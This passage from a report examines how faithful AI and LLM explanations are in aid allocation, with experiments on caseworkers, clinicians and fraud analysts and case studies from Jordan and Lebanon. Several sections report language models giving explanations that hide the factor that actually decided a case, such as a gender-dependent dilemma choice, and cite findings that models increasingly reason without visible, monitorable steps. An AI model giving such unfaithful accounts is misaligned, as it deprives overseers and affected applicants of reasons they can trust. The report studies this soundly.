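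Disclosing race in the prompt caused a subtler problem in the more faithful models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a statement that race and gender had played no role to its explanations for 38% of non-white law-school applicants and 12% of white ones. The statement was true, but it used up part of the 250-word limit. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 15% of the features outside the top three, compared with 28% when the prompt left race out. Only the two most faithful models showed no significant differences between groups, and only when the prompt left out attributes like race. The samples were too small to rule out minor differences.

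An agency can catch many of these errors before anyone reads the text. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) built a loop in which one program extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from a narrative, compares them with the SHAP table and sends any mismatches back for rewriting. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of unfaithful narratives fell from 30 to 3 out of 100 within three rounds. Versions that also revised for smoother prose made the order of the features less accurate on four of the five datasets.

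The loop uses the SHAP table as ground truth, so a narrative that passes has every weakness of the SHAP values. It can also contain an invented link between the roof and the children.

### When the language model gives its own reasons

A language model that makes a recommendation can justify it afterwards or write out its reasoning first. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls step-by-step text written before an answer "chain-of-thought reasoning". The same model writes the answer and both kinds of text, but the text may not describe what produced the answer.

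*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, February 2026) presents a test that applies to any such explanation. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with a similar case. The researchers gave 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, short descriptions of people from seven datasets. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. The researchers then chose a second real case that differed from the first in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the original model's answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.

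Let $A_0$ be the share of correct predictions without the explanation and $A_1$ the share with it. The normalised gain is

$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0},$$

the fraction of the remaining errors that the explanation removes. If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 9 of 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations raised accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain was between 11% and 37%, so even the best explanations left almost two-thirds of the errors in place. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. But for one model that the team ran repeatedly, a perfect observer could have reached a normalised gain of 78%, while the model's explanations achieved only 36%.

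Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from another developer's model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take this drop as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own workings, which is a fair reading because the drop is consistent across all five model families. Still, about nine-tenths of the gain came from things an outsider could have written after seeing the case and the answer.

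In 5% to 15% of the pairs, the explanation was highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it. The smallest models had the highest rates, and the leading ones were mostly between 6% and 9%. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the team swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Someone who saw only the original answer would have had no reason to suspect that gender mattered.

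Explanations helped least with such dilemmas (an average gain of 6%) and most with a diabetes dataset (43%). This is discouraging for allocation, since choosing between two families who both need a flat is more like these dilemmas than like diagnosing diabetes. But the results do not suggest that models generally hide bias. For income predictions, explanations were no more misleading when the two cases differed in sex or race, but they were more misleading when the cases differed in education or occupation.

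Other research looks for specific omissions. A researcher plants a cue in the question, such as a hint at one answer, and checks whether the model's explanation mentions the cue when its answer follows it. Mayne and colleagues cite studies of this kind, including a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues whose title gives its finding, "Reasoning models don't always say what they think". Mayne and colleagues object that newer models follow planted cues less often, which leaves fewer cases to check. The objection does not make the earlier findings wrong. Explanations can be useful on average and still omit the factor that decided a particular case, and a refused applicant cares about her own case. In a housing file, a natural cue would be a previous caseworker's note calling the family "difficult". An agency could delete the note, run the file again and see whether the recommendation changes.

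The visible reasoning of the newest models may also be a less complete record of how they reach their answers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tests leading models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people oversee these models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

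Judging who is most vulnerable is a different kind of task from these mathematics problems, but a caseworker can compare two household files in a few minutes. A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without visible steps probably doesn't need them to choose between two files. Its written reasoning may then be accurate, but the choice doesn't depend on it.

### Ranking people for scarce housing

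Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, tested two language models as allocators on the records of people who sought help with homelessness in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. The city had scored these people's vulnerability with the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire covering housing history, health and social support. The researchers showed each model the answers of two households at a time and asked which should get the more intensive help. They did this for about 40% of possible pairs, combined the choices into a ranking, and repeated the whole procedure.

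The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The last two columns show one figure per run.

| Group | LLaMA, between runs | DeepSeek, between runs | LLaMA and VI-SPDAT | DeepSeek and VI-SPDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| 698 families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
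| 561 young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

The disagreement with the VI-SPDAT does not prove the language models wrong, because critics have long accused the questionnaire of bias and oversimplification. The disagreement between runs is harder to justify, because neither the model nor the households had changed. The questionnaire answers that seemed to drive the rankings also changed between runs. For families, sleeping in a car had almost no influence in one LLaMA run but the most of any answer in the next. The team inferred these influences from a simpler model fitted to each ranking, so these estimates are themselves post-hoc explanations and may be unreliable for rare answers.

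Pokharel and colleagues also gave ten published pairs of households to eight other models, most of them larger. When given only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, each model followed a consistent policy. GPT-3.5 nearly always chose the household at higher risk, and the other seven favoured the one at lower risk. Reasonable people defend both policies, since the first helps the most vulnerable and the second helps those most likely to stay housed. The agency may not know that it has adopted either policy, and a fluent justification for the policy would tell the applicant little about why the agency adopted it.

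A year later, in *Can LLMs Rank?*, the same team (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) got much more stable rankings from the St. Louis records. They used three small models, defined vulnerability in the prompt and asked for a short justification with each choice. They measured agreement between runs with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It was between about 0.85 and 0.93, so only 3% to 7% of pairs changed order. Because the team had changed both the prompt and most of the models, we can't tell which change helped. But the results show that small language models don't have to be as inconsistent as they were in 2025.

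The choices within a single run still contradicted each other. A model might rank household A above B, B above C, and C above A. Pokharel and colleagues count these circular triples, $T$, and compare them with the largest possible number:

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}.$$

With hundreds of households, about $(1-\zeta)/4$ of triples are circular. The models' $\zeta$ ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, so roughly 2% to 5% of their triples were circular, compared with 25% if a coin toss decided each pair. This share stayed about the same as the number of households grew, whereas it would have fallen if the models had confused only households with nearly equal needs. Qwen had the most stable rankings but also the largest share of circular triples, so an agency that checked only whether two runs agree would have missed the problem.

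In a circular triple, the model can give a sensible reason for each choice: A has been homeless longer than B, B is in worse health than C, and C has younger children than A. No ranking can respect all three choices, so the households' final order depends on how the program combines them, which isn't included in any of the written reasons. Even without contradictions, picking one reason to answer "why am I so far down the list?" would be arbitrary, because a single adult's place in the St. Louis ranking came from about 130 comparisons, each with its own justification.

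Pokharel and colleagues found occasional outputs that named one household as the decision but then argued for the other. They used another language model to work out which household was meant, and they do not report how often these mismatches occurred. An agency that filed such text as the reason for its decision would have a record supporting the household it did not choose.

All the ranking experiments on the St. Louis questionnaires used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The leading models of late 2026 are far larger and may well be more consistent. The team chose small models because the records were confidential and could not leave its own computers. Many aid agencies have to protect their data in the same way, but the smaller models that are easiest to run locally were also the least faithful at putting SHAP values into words.

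A reason from a single run is weak evidence about a recommendation that another run might reverse. Suppose a model recommends a family for a flat, and its stated reason is that the family has been sleeping in a car. The agency can run the model 20 times on the original file and 20 times on a copy in which the family is staying at a relative's house. If the model recommends the family in 18 of the first 20 runs and 6 of the second 20, sleeping in the car affected the recommendation. If the counts are 18 and 17, the stated reason made little difference on its own, although it might still have mattered if another hardship in the file was also enough for a recommendation.

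## Do explanations improve the decisions of caseworkers and other staff?

A caseworker may understand a faithful explanation and still make the same decision they would have made without it. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to compare staff who see a prediction and its explanation with staff who see only the prediction. Some of the predictions have to be wrong, because explanations are meant to help staff tell good recommendations from bad ones. Following a wrong recommendation is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance.

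Suppose each decision is a yes or a no. Let $q$ be the share of recommendations that are right, $r_1$ the share of right recommendations that a caseworker follows, and $r_0$ the share of wrong ones that she follows. Her accuracy is then

$$A = q\,r_1 + (1-q)(1-r_0).$$

An explanation might persuade a caseworker to follow recommendations more often, whether or not they are right. If the shares of right and wrong recommendations she follows both rise by $\Delta$, her accuracy changes by $(2q-1)\Delta$, where $q$ is the share of recommendations that are right. A rise of 10 percentage points therefore adds 6 points of accuracy when 80% of the recommendations are right, and takes away 6 points when only 20% are. An experiment with a good model can thus make an explanation look useful even if it doesn't help her spot wrong recommendations.

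### Professional fraud analysts

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the most realistic experiments, with three professional analysts who check online purchases for fraud. A random forest gives each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. With a few exceptions, the shop automatically approves purchases below 500 and declines those above 617, and the analysts review the rest. The model's scores are least decisive for these purchases, as they are for applicants near a cut-off. The analysts could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

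The experiment compared seven displays, using 500 real purchases for each. One showed only the purchase data, and another added the model's score. Three added an explanation from Tree SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, which also divides a tree model's output among its features. The last two were placebos whose "explanations" listed either random features or obviously irrelevant ones, such as the final digits of an internet address.

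Amarasinghe and colleagues measured mistakes by what they cost the shop. With the values they chose, the share of possible revenue lost is

$$\frac{0.8\,V_{\text{blocked}} + 3\,V_{\text{fraud}}}{4\,V_{\text{honest}}},$$

where $V_{\text{blocked}}$ is the value of honest purchases the analysts declined, $V_{\text{fraud}}$ is the value of fraudulent ones they approved, and $V_{\text{honest}}$ is the value of all honest purchases. Approving a $100 fraud costs $300, because it attracts more fraud and possible penalties. Declining an honest $100 purchase costs $80, because some customers pay another way and most come back.

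| Display | Revenue lost | Seconds per case | Accuracy | Passed to a senior colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 5.9% |
| data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 2.2% |
| with Tree SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 3.2% |
| with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 2.8% |
| with LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 2.6% |
| with random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 1.2% |
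| with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 1.6% |

The score alone made the analysts 28 seconds faster and about six percentage points more accurate. It did not significantly reduce lost revenue, because it mostly stopped them from declining legitimate purchases and hardly helped them catch fraud. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve any measure, and random explanations did about as well as real ones. Tree SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per case and TreeInterpreter by about 14.

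With the real explanations, the analysts said they were sure of their decision over 10 percentage points more often than with the score alone. They rated the placebo explanations poorly, so they could tell something was wrong, but their decisions were no worse with them.

The experiment could have missed a small benefit. By the usual standards, 500 purchases per display are enough to detect only differences in accuracy of about seven percentage points or more, and only about 75 of the 500 were fraudulent. The analysts also saw the displays in a fixed order, with Tree SHAP as the first explanation, so part of the slowdown may have come from lack of practice.

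### Why simpler experiments found larger benefits

In 2021, Jesus and colleagues tested the same three methods with the same analysts and attributed a significant gain in accuracy to the explanations. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, that study differed from the analysts' normal work in several ways. Half the purchases were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those the analysts usually review. The study counted every mistake equally, whatever the purchase was worth, and analysts could not pass a case to a senior colleague.

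The same explanation can raise accuracy where fraud is common and lower it where fraud is less common. Suppose an explanation makes analysts more suspicious, and they catch 10 more of every 100 frauds but decline 5 more of every 100 honest purchases. Accuracy rises by 2.5 percentage points if half the purchases are fraudulent, but falls by 2.75 points if 15% are. An aid agency would face the same problem if it tested explanations on a sample with many wrongly scored households and then used them on a register where such households are rare. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all of these conditions at once, however, so we can't tell which one mattered most.

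Other studies don't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which five anaesthetists judged the risk that a patient's blood oxygen would fall during surgery. The anaesthetists did better with a prediction and a SHAP explanation than with neither, but none of them saw the prediction alone, so the explanation may have contributed nothing.

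Asking staff whether an explanation helped doesn't reliably show whether it changed their decisions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients described on a screen. An AI suggestion strongly influenced the doses, but adding a simple list of important features did not increase its influence. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions.

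### Doctors with a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a biased model. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six of the descriptions came with AI predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with these predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from one they had made systematically biased.

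Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises the results. With the standard model's predictions and explanations, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over what participants managed without AI. With the biased predictions, it fell by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not prevent the drop. The gain combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation, so it is little evidence of what explanations add. The result for the biased model is more informative because it tests whether explanations warn staff about a faulty recommendation, which is what an agency would most want them to do.

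To use such a warning, a caseworker has to notice the bad reason and then work out what the recommendation should have been. Suppose a model scores every household in one district too low because the district's register is out of date. The explanation may correctly list the district as the main reason for a low score. But poverty differs between districts, so the caseworker can't tell from the explanation whether the scores overstate a real difference or reflect one that doesn't exist.

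Even when a model is good, explanations may add little to its predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when the program also highlighted the parts of the scan that had influenced its predictions. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it examined (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so the wider medical evidence is weak both for and against the usefulness of explanations.

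### Explanations for child-protection screeners

Child-protection screeners, who have only minutes to decide whether a report needs an investigation, do work much closer to aid allocation. In the study that produced the explanation tool Sibyl, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) first watched 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county review past reports with a risk score from 1 to 20. The score reflected the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The teams tended to ignore the score when it disagreed with their intuition. One team said it wished it knew how the model had arrived at the score.

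Zytek and colleagues then designed five kinds of explanation and discussed them with the screeners. One was a list of SHAP values, and another was a "sandbox" that let users change a child's record and see the new score. The other three showed similar past cases, the model's most important features overall, and the features of earlier children with the same score. The screeners rejected the similar cases because they feared repeating old biases. They also worried that colleagues would read the sandbox as advice about what would make a child safer.

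Thirteen screeners tested the tool on real descriptions of alleged abuse combined with artificial family records, completing 73 case analyses. They rated the SHAP list as helpful in 91.8% of these. No other display reached 21%, and nobody chose the overall ranking of features. The screeners criticized the first version of the list for showing more than 400 features, many of which barely affected the score, and for treating a child's age and age group as separate features with apparently contradictory effects. Zytek and colleagues shortened the default list to ten features and merged the overlapping ones.

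These ratings show what screeners liked, but the test had no group that saw only the score, and Zytek and colleagues did not measure whether the screeners' decisions were right. The fraud analysts also felt more confident with explanations that didn't improve their work. The most common reason the screeners gave for trusting the model was that they agreed with its score, which is a poor sign for a tool that should help them when they disagree.

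### A randomised trial without the explanation

Researchers registered a larger trial in child protection with the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for experiments. They intended to compare four conditions: no score, a score, a score with an explanation, and an explanation without the score. The explanation would have included feature contributions and a sandbox, like Sibyl's. The partner organisation then asked for a simpler design because the full one was not feasible, so the trial compared only the score with no score and did not test the effect of explanations.

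*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a field experiment with 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of about five people discussed each report and decided whether to send an investigator. For a random selection of families, the teams could look up the highest risk score among each family's children. They knew what the model predicted and what kind of information it used, but received no explanation of why a score was high or low.

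Children in the group with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions with injuries, though this difference alone was not statistically significant at the 5% level ($p = 0.068$). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations ($p = 0.046$). Grimon and Mills chose the six components before the analysis but did not specify in advance how to combine them. The result was similar with most other ways of combining them, so the benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

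The staff achieved this by choosing better among families with similar scores, not by following the score. They investigated as many families as before, about 30%, and did not investigate more of the children with high scores. But the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm than those left alone by teams without the score. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% for teams without the score.

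The teams could do this because they had information the model lacked. The model relied mainly on a family's past contact with the authorities and did not use the new allegation. Suppose two children both score 17 because their families have long histories, but one report repeats an old complaint and the other says that a violent partner has just moved in. A team can tell these cases apart even though their scores are the same. Grimon and Mills looked for signs of this in the teams' discussion notes. When teams had the score, the share of cases in which they mentioned siblings or custody was 4.1 percentage points higher, and the share in which they used words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", was 4.3 points higher.

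Grimon and Mills suggest that a summary of the family's history left staff more time to think about what had changed. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty, which fits this account. However, the changes in wording are small, and they can't rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have reminded staff to consider the history.

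The trial also had no group in which the score decided automatically, because the law would not allow it. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how automation would have performed, using assumptions that favoured it. Staff with the score did slightly better than this estimate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills write in their summary that people and algorithm together would outperform automation, but the evidence on child harm does not support so strong a claim. The evidence is clearer that more Hispanic and low-income children would have been investigated under an automatic rule than by staff without the score.

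The trial suggests that staff can benefit from an unexplained score if they know what it leaves out. A screener who learns once that the model ignores the current allegation can apply this to every case. A SHAP list would mostly have repeated the family history that the score already summarised. It might have helped a team find an error in that history, or used up the one or two minutes that screeners typically spend discussing a decision after going through the details.

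A second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records. With the score, they directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that a screening tool in Allegheny County narrowed the gap between Black and white children in investigations and removals. Both studies measure the effect of a score, so they cannot show what an explanation would add.

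### Why people trust the explanations they agree with

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, varied an explanation's faithfulness separately from its agreement with what people already know. They showed 22 computer science students and 22 doctors images that a model had supposedly classified. In one task, the model had to distinguish two lung conditions in chest X-rays. The explanation highlighted either the medically relevant area or an irrelevant one, and came with a very high or very low faithfulness score. Participants then rated whether they would recommend the model, from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). All the models and explanations were invented, and the researchers told participants that every model was 97% accurate.

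| Effect on trust, chest X-rays | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| relevant area instead of irrelevant, high faithfulness | +1.81 | +0.23 |
| relevant area instead of irrelevant, low faithfulness | +1.11 | 0 |
| high faithfulness instead of low, relevant area | +0.82 | +0.32 |
| high faithfulness instead of low, irrelevant area | +0.11 | +0.09 |

Only the two effects of the highlighted area on doctors were statistically significant. Doctors trusted a model more if its explanation highlighted the right area, even when they could see from the score that the explanation did not describe the model. Students who had just learned to tell male from female butterflies showed the same bias towards explanations that matched their new knowledge.

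Han and colleagues offer only thin evidence for their further conclusion that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness. Across the two tasks with lay participants, faithfulness had a significant effect in only one of four comparisons. The participants also had the advantage of a simple faithfulness score next to each explanation, which ordinary explanation software doesn't give caseworkers.

Judging a model by its reasons is reasonable when the explanation is known to be faithful, because if the reason is strange, the model may well be wrong. It is less reliable when nobody has checked the explanation. A caseworker who expects poor roofs to indicate poverty will accept "poor roof" whether the model used the roof or the explanation program exaggerated the roof's effect. She will look more closely only at explanations that surprise her, so she will miss errors that seem plausible.

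Persuasive wording can make this worse. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, an experiment from May 2026, compared predictions alone with neutral explanations and with explanations that a language model had written to persuade. With predictions alone, 24 of 80 participants were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones. This analysis was exploratory, but the experiment's other results showed no benefit from persuasion either.

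The form of the explanation can also affect whether people follow wrong recommendations. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites an earlier stock-trading experiment in which the AI was sometimes confident and wrong. People followed these wrong recommendations more often when the explanation showed similar examples than when it listed features or gave a rule. The child-protection screeners who rejected the display of similar cases may therefore have been right to be cautious.

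Explanations take time to read, which matters when staff are under time pressure. An analyst who takes 51.3 seconds per case can review 70 cases an hour, but only 53 at the 67.3 seconds measured with Tree SHAP. An aid office with a fixed number of staff would have to leave some files unread to make time for the explanations. People often feel that they understand a case after reading SHAP charts, so a hurried caseworker may instead glance at the explanation and skip the file.

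### When explanations make checking cheap

People may follow wrong recommendations because checking them seems to take more effort than it is worth. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in a series of experiments. On harder tasks, people used the explanations and followed fewer wrong recommendations than people who saw only predictions. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when people could earn a larger bonus for correct answers. Vasconcelos et al. conclude that over-reliance is at least partly a choice, and that better design can therefore change it.

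In a simplified version of this reasoning, a caseworker checks a recommendation if

$$p\,g > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that it is wrong, $g$ is the value to her of catching a mistake, and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong and catching a mistake saves her 20 minutes of later work. A check is then worth one minute of her time on average. If she has to read the whole file for three minutes, she will skip it. If the explanation says that the score depends on "no regular wage" and she can find the payslips in 30 seconds, she will look.

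The same rule accounts for why so many explanations fail to help. A list of SHAP values shows the caseworker which entries affected the score, but she may need a home visit to find out whether they are correct. No list makes it easy to check whether a family is poorer than its score suggests. An agency could reduce the effort of checking by linking each reason to the document or interview answer it came from. It could also give staff more reason to check by crediting them for the errors they find, since a manager who measures only the number of files completed is rewarding over-reliance.

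An explanation also has to contain something useful that the person hasn't already taken into account. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments, one in which people judged whether a text was deceptive and one in which they judged whether it expressed a positive or negative opinion. It estimates that perfect use of the information in the texts could have improved accuracy over the AI's prediction alone by roughly 10% in the deception experiment and 15% in the opinion experiment. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions about deception. They hardly helped people judge opinions, because they contained almost no information that people had not already used.

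The difference makes sense because most people can see whether a review is favourable, but few know which words tend to indicate a lie. *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends first observing how people decide without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they missed. For example, a child-protection team that regularly overlooks an older sibling's record might gain a lot from one line about it, while a list of past reports would add little for a team that already reads the family's whole history.

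Expertise can help people use explanations. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* cites an earlier experiment on predicting whether defendants would reoffend, a subject participants knew something about. Feature contributions improved participants' understanding of the model, awareness of its uncertainty and ability to trust it to the right degree more than the other explanations did. This result and the finding that experts trust whatever matches their beliefs can both be true, because knowledge helps people recognise bad reasons but also makes them too ready to accept familiar ones.

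*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped clinicians diagnose sore throats remotely, but all the advice it tested was correct. So $q$ was 1 in the formula for accuracy, and anything that made clinicians follow the advice more often would have helped just as much. The result is useful for a service whose staff reject too much good advice, but it doesn't show that the explanations would help them reject bad advice.

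### What laypeople understand about public algorithms

Explanations may also help people judge whether an agency should use a system at all. In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) explained an Austrian algorithm to 30 people, including potential users and people it might affect. Austria's public employment agency had planned to use the algorithm to sort job seekers by their chances of finding work. The agency would have given regular support to those with medium chances, given less support to those with high chances, and referred those with low chances to another facility.

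All participants saw a flow chart following a fictional job seeker called Hannah, and received further information in writing, in conversation or through an interactive display. Afterwards, they could discuss whether the system was fair, although how detailed and sound their arguments were depended on how well they had understood it. Fairness was hard to judge because the model lowered its predictions for women and for some nationalities, and a lower prediction could lead to either more support or a referral away from the regular service. Nobody could judge the effect without knowing the allocation rule. Unlike a SHAP list, the explanation covered the whole process, including the employee who confirmed each result.

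A later study by Schmude and colleagues, also called *Better Together?*, used the same algorithm with 43 laypeople. They could choose among 36 short answers to questions about the system's data, workings, use and social context. Twelve people worked alone and the others in eight groups. Those who worked alone studied the explanations in more depth and did better on the tasks, while the groups were good at building a shared understanding and finding arguments for and against using the system. An agency could therefore let staff or residents study a proposed system alone before they discuss it together.

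Neither of these studies included people who received no explanation, so they can't show how much the explanations added. People's preferences are again a poor guide to which explanations help them. Schmude and colleagues cite research in which lay users preferred visual explanations but performed better with written ones.

### The missing humanitarian experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether post-hoc explanations improve the decisions of humanitarian staff who allocate aid or place refugees. The randomised trial of refugee placement in Switzerland tested the matching rather than explanations of it, and the Dutch placement staff see no explanations. Carrillo and colleagues built explanations for social workers in Costa Rica but do not report comparing decisions made with and without them. The nearest evidence comes from child protection, medicine and fraud detection,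 and it gives agencies little reason to expect that adding a SHAP chart alone will improve decisions.

An agency could test explanations on practice files without affecting any family. It would plant errors in some files, such as a missing child or a wage entered twice, and randomly assign caseworkers to different displays. One group would see only the score, a second would also see a short note on information the model lacks, and a third would see the score with a local explanation. A fourth group would get a placebo explanation, to test whether an explanation's content matters or merely its presence. The agency would count how many planted errors each group caught, how many correct records they changed, and how long they took.

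Such a test does not have to be very large. If caseworkers catch 40% of the errors with the score alone and 50% with an explanation, about 385 files with errors per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a rise in overall accuracy from 80% to 83% would take about 2,600 files per group. Both numbers would be higher if some caseworkers were much better than others, because files reviewed by the same person are not independent.

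## What are applicants told, and what must they be told?

Refused applicants usually have only a short message to help them decide whether to appeal, correct an entry or look for help elsewhere, while a caseworker who doubts a recommendation can check the file for the mistake.

### Jordan: "not among the poorest"

Jordan's National Aid Fund runs Takaful, a programme that pays selected households 40 to 136 dinars a month ($56 to $192). Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes the programme based on 70 interviews, World Bank documents and the fund's answers. The fund first removes households that don't meet basic conditions, such as having a Jordanian head and living below the official poverty line. It then estimates the income and wealth of the rest from 57 indicators, ranks them and pays the poorest. The others learn that they are "not among the poorest".

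This message is more accurate than "you are not poor", because every household in the ranking has already passed a poverty check. But it contains no rank, no cut-off and no entry the household could check, so people guess at the reason. Mariam, who lives in a poor village in the south, received payments in 2021 and lost them in 2022. She blames the family's car, which they use to fetch water. The Star's *In Middle East, poor miss out as 'faulty' algorithms target aid* (2023) reports that Maysa, an unemployed mother, thinks the fund treated her as a single person because of her children's status.

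Both guesses are plausible, but neither woman can find out whether hers is right. The fund confirmed that owning an older car lowers a household's chances and that owning a car less than five years old disqualifies it. The fund also counts only Jordanian citizens when it measures household size, and Jordanian women can't pass on their citizenship as men can.

A SHAP list for the ranking would help with some of these questions, but Takaful's other rules limit how much it could explain. A newer car excludes a household whatever its score, so in that case the reason lies outside the model. Declared income can also replace the model's estimate, because the fund ranks households by

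$$\text{income used} = \max(\text{declared income},\ \text{estimated income}).$$

Abdelhameed, a father of two who works in a coffee shop in Amman, earns 250 dinars a month and spends 460. His siblings abroad sometimes cover part of the gap. He could submit his application only after he lowered his reported expenses to match his income. The fund disputes this and says applicants can report expenses up to about 20% above income, but that would still have limited him to 300. Suppose the fund used the 57 indicators to estimate his income at 210 dinars. It would still rank him by the 250 he declared, so a list of what each indicator contributed would explain an estimate the fund didn't use. Even a faithful explanation of his ranking would describe an application with false expenses, because the form wouldn't accept his real ones.

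Mariam wants to know why her result changed from one year to the next. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the old and new formulas, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ her family's old and new records. The change in the family's score has two parts:

$$f_2(x_2) - f_1(x_1) = \underbrace{f_2(x_2) - f_2(x_1)}_{\text{changes in the record}} + \underbrace{f_2(x_1) - f_1(x_1)}_{\text{changes in the formula}}.$$

Suppose the family's need score fell from 0.58 to 0.52, and the old record scores 0.53 under the new formula. Then 0.01 of the fall comes from the change in the record and 0.05 from the change in the formula. A SHAP explanation that used the old record as its reference would account for only the 0.01, and it might list the car as the main factor. If the fund raised the cut-off, the family could lose its payments even if its score stayed the same.

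The fund refused to disclose the full list of indicators and their weights, which it described as internal and "constantly changing". That is a poor reason for secrecy, because a household that loses its payments when the formula changes needs to know that its own circumstances were not the cause. The formula has probably changed since then, because WTOP's *Rights group* (2023) reported in June that the government and the World Bank planned to release a revised version in July.

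Human Rights Watch campaigns for universal benefits in place of poverty targeting, and its interviews show what can go wrong but not how often. The World Bank replied that Takaful is among the most redistributive and cost-effective anti-poverty programmes in Jordan. Both may be right, since a programme can reach poor people fairly well on average and still give the households it refuses no reason they can use.

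### Lebanon: ranking people who are nearly all in severe need

In Lebanon, aid agencies use a proxy means test to decide which refugee households get cash. De Soye and Saghir (2026), in *The hidden costs of opaque targeting*, cite a 2022 evaluation of the joint cash programme run by the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and the World Food Programme. The programme classed around 90% of refugee households as severely vulnerable, and the test was poor at distinguishing among them.

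A simple calculation shows why. Suppose two households' spending per person really differs by $5 a month, and the formula's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $20. The chance that it ranks the poorer household as poorer is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{5}{20\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.57,$$

which is only a little better than tossing a coin.

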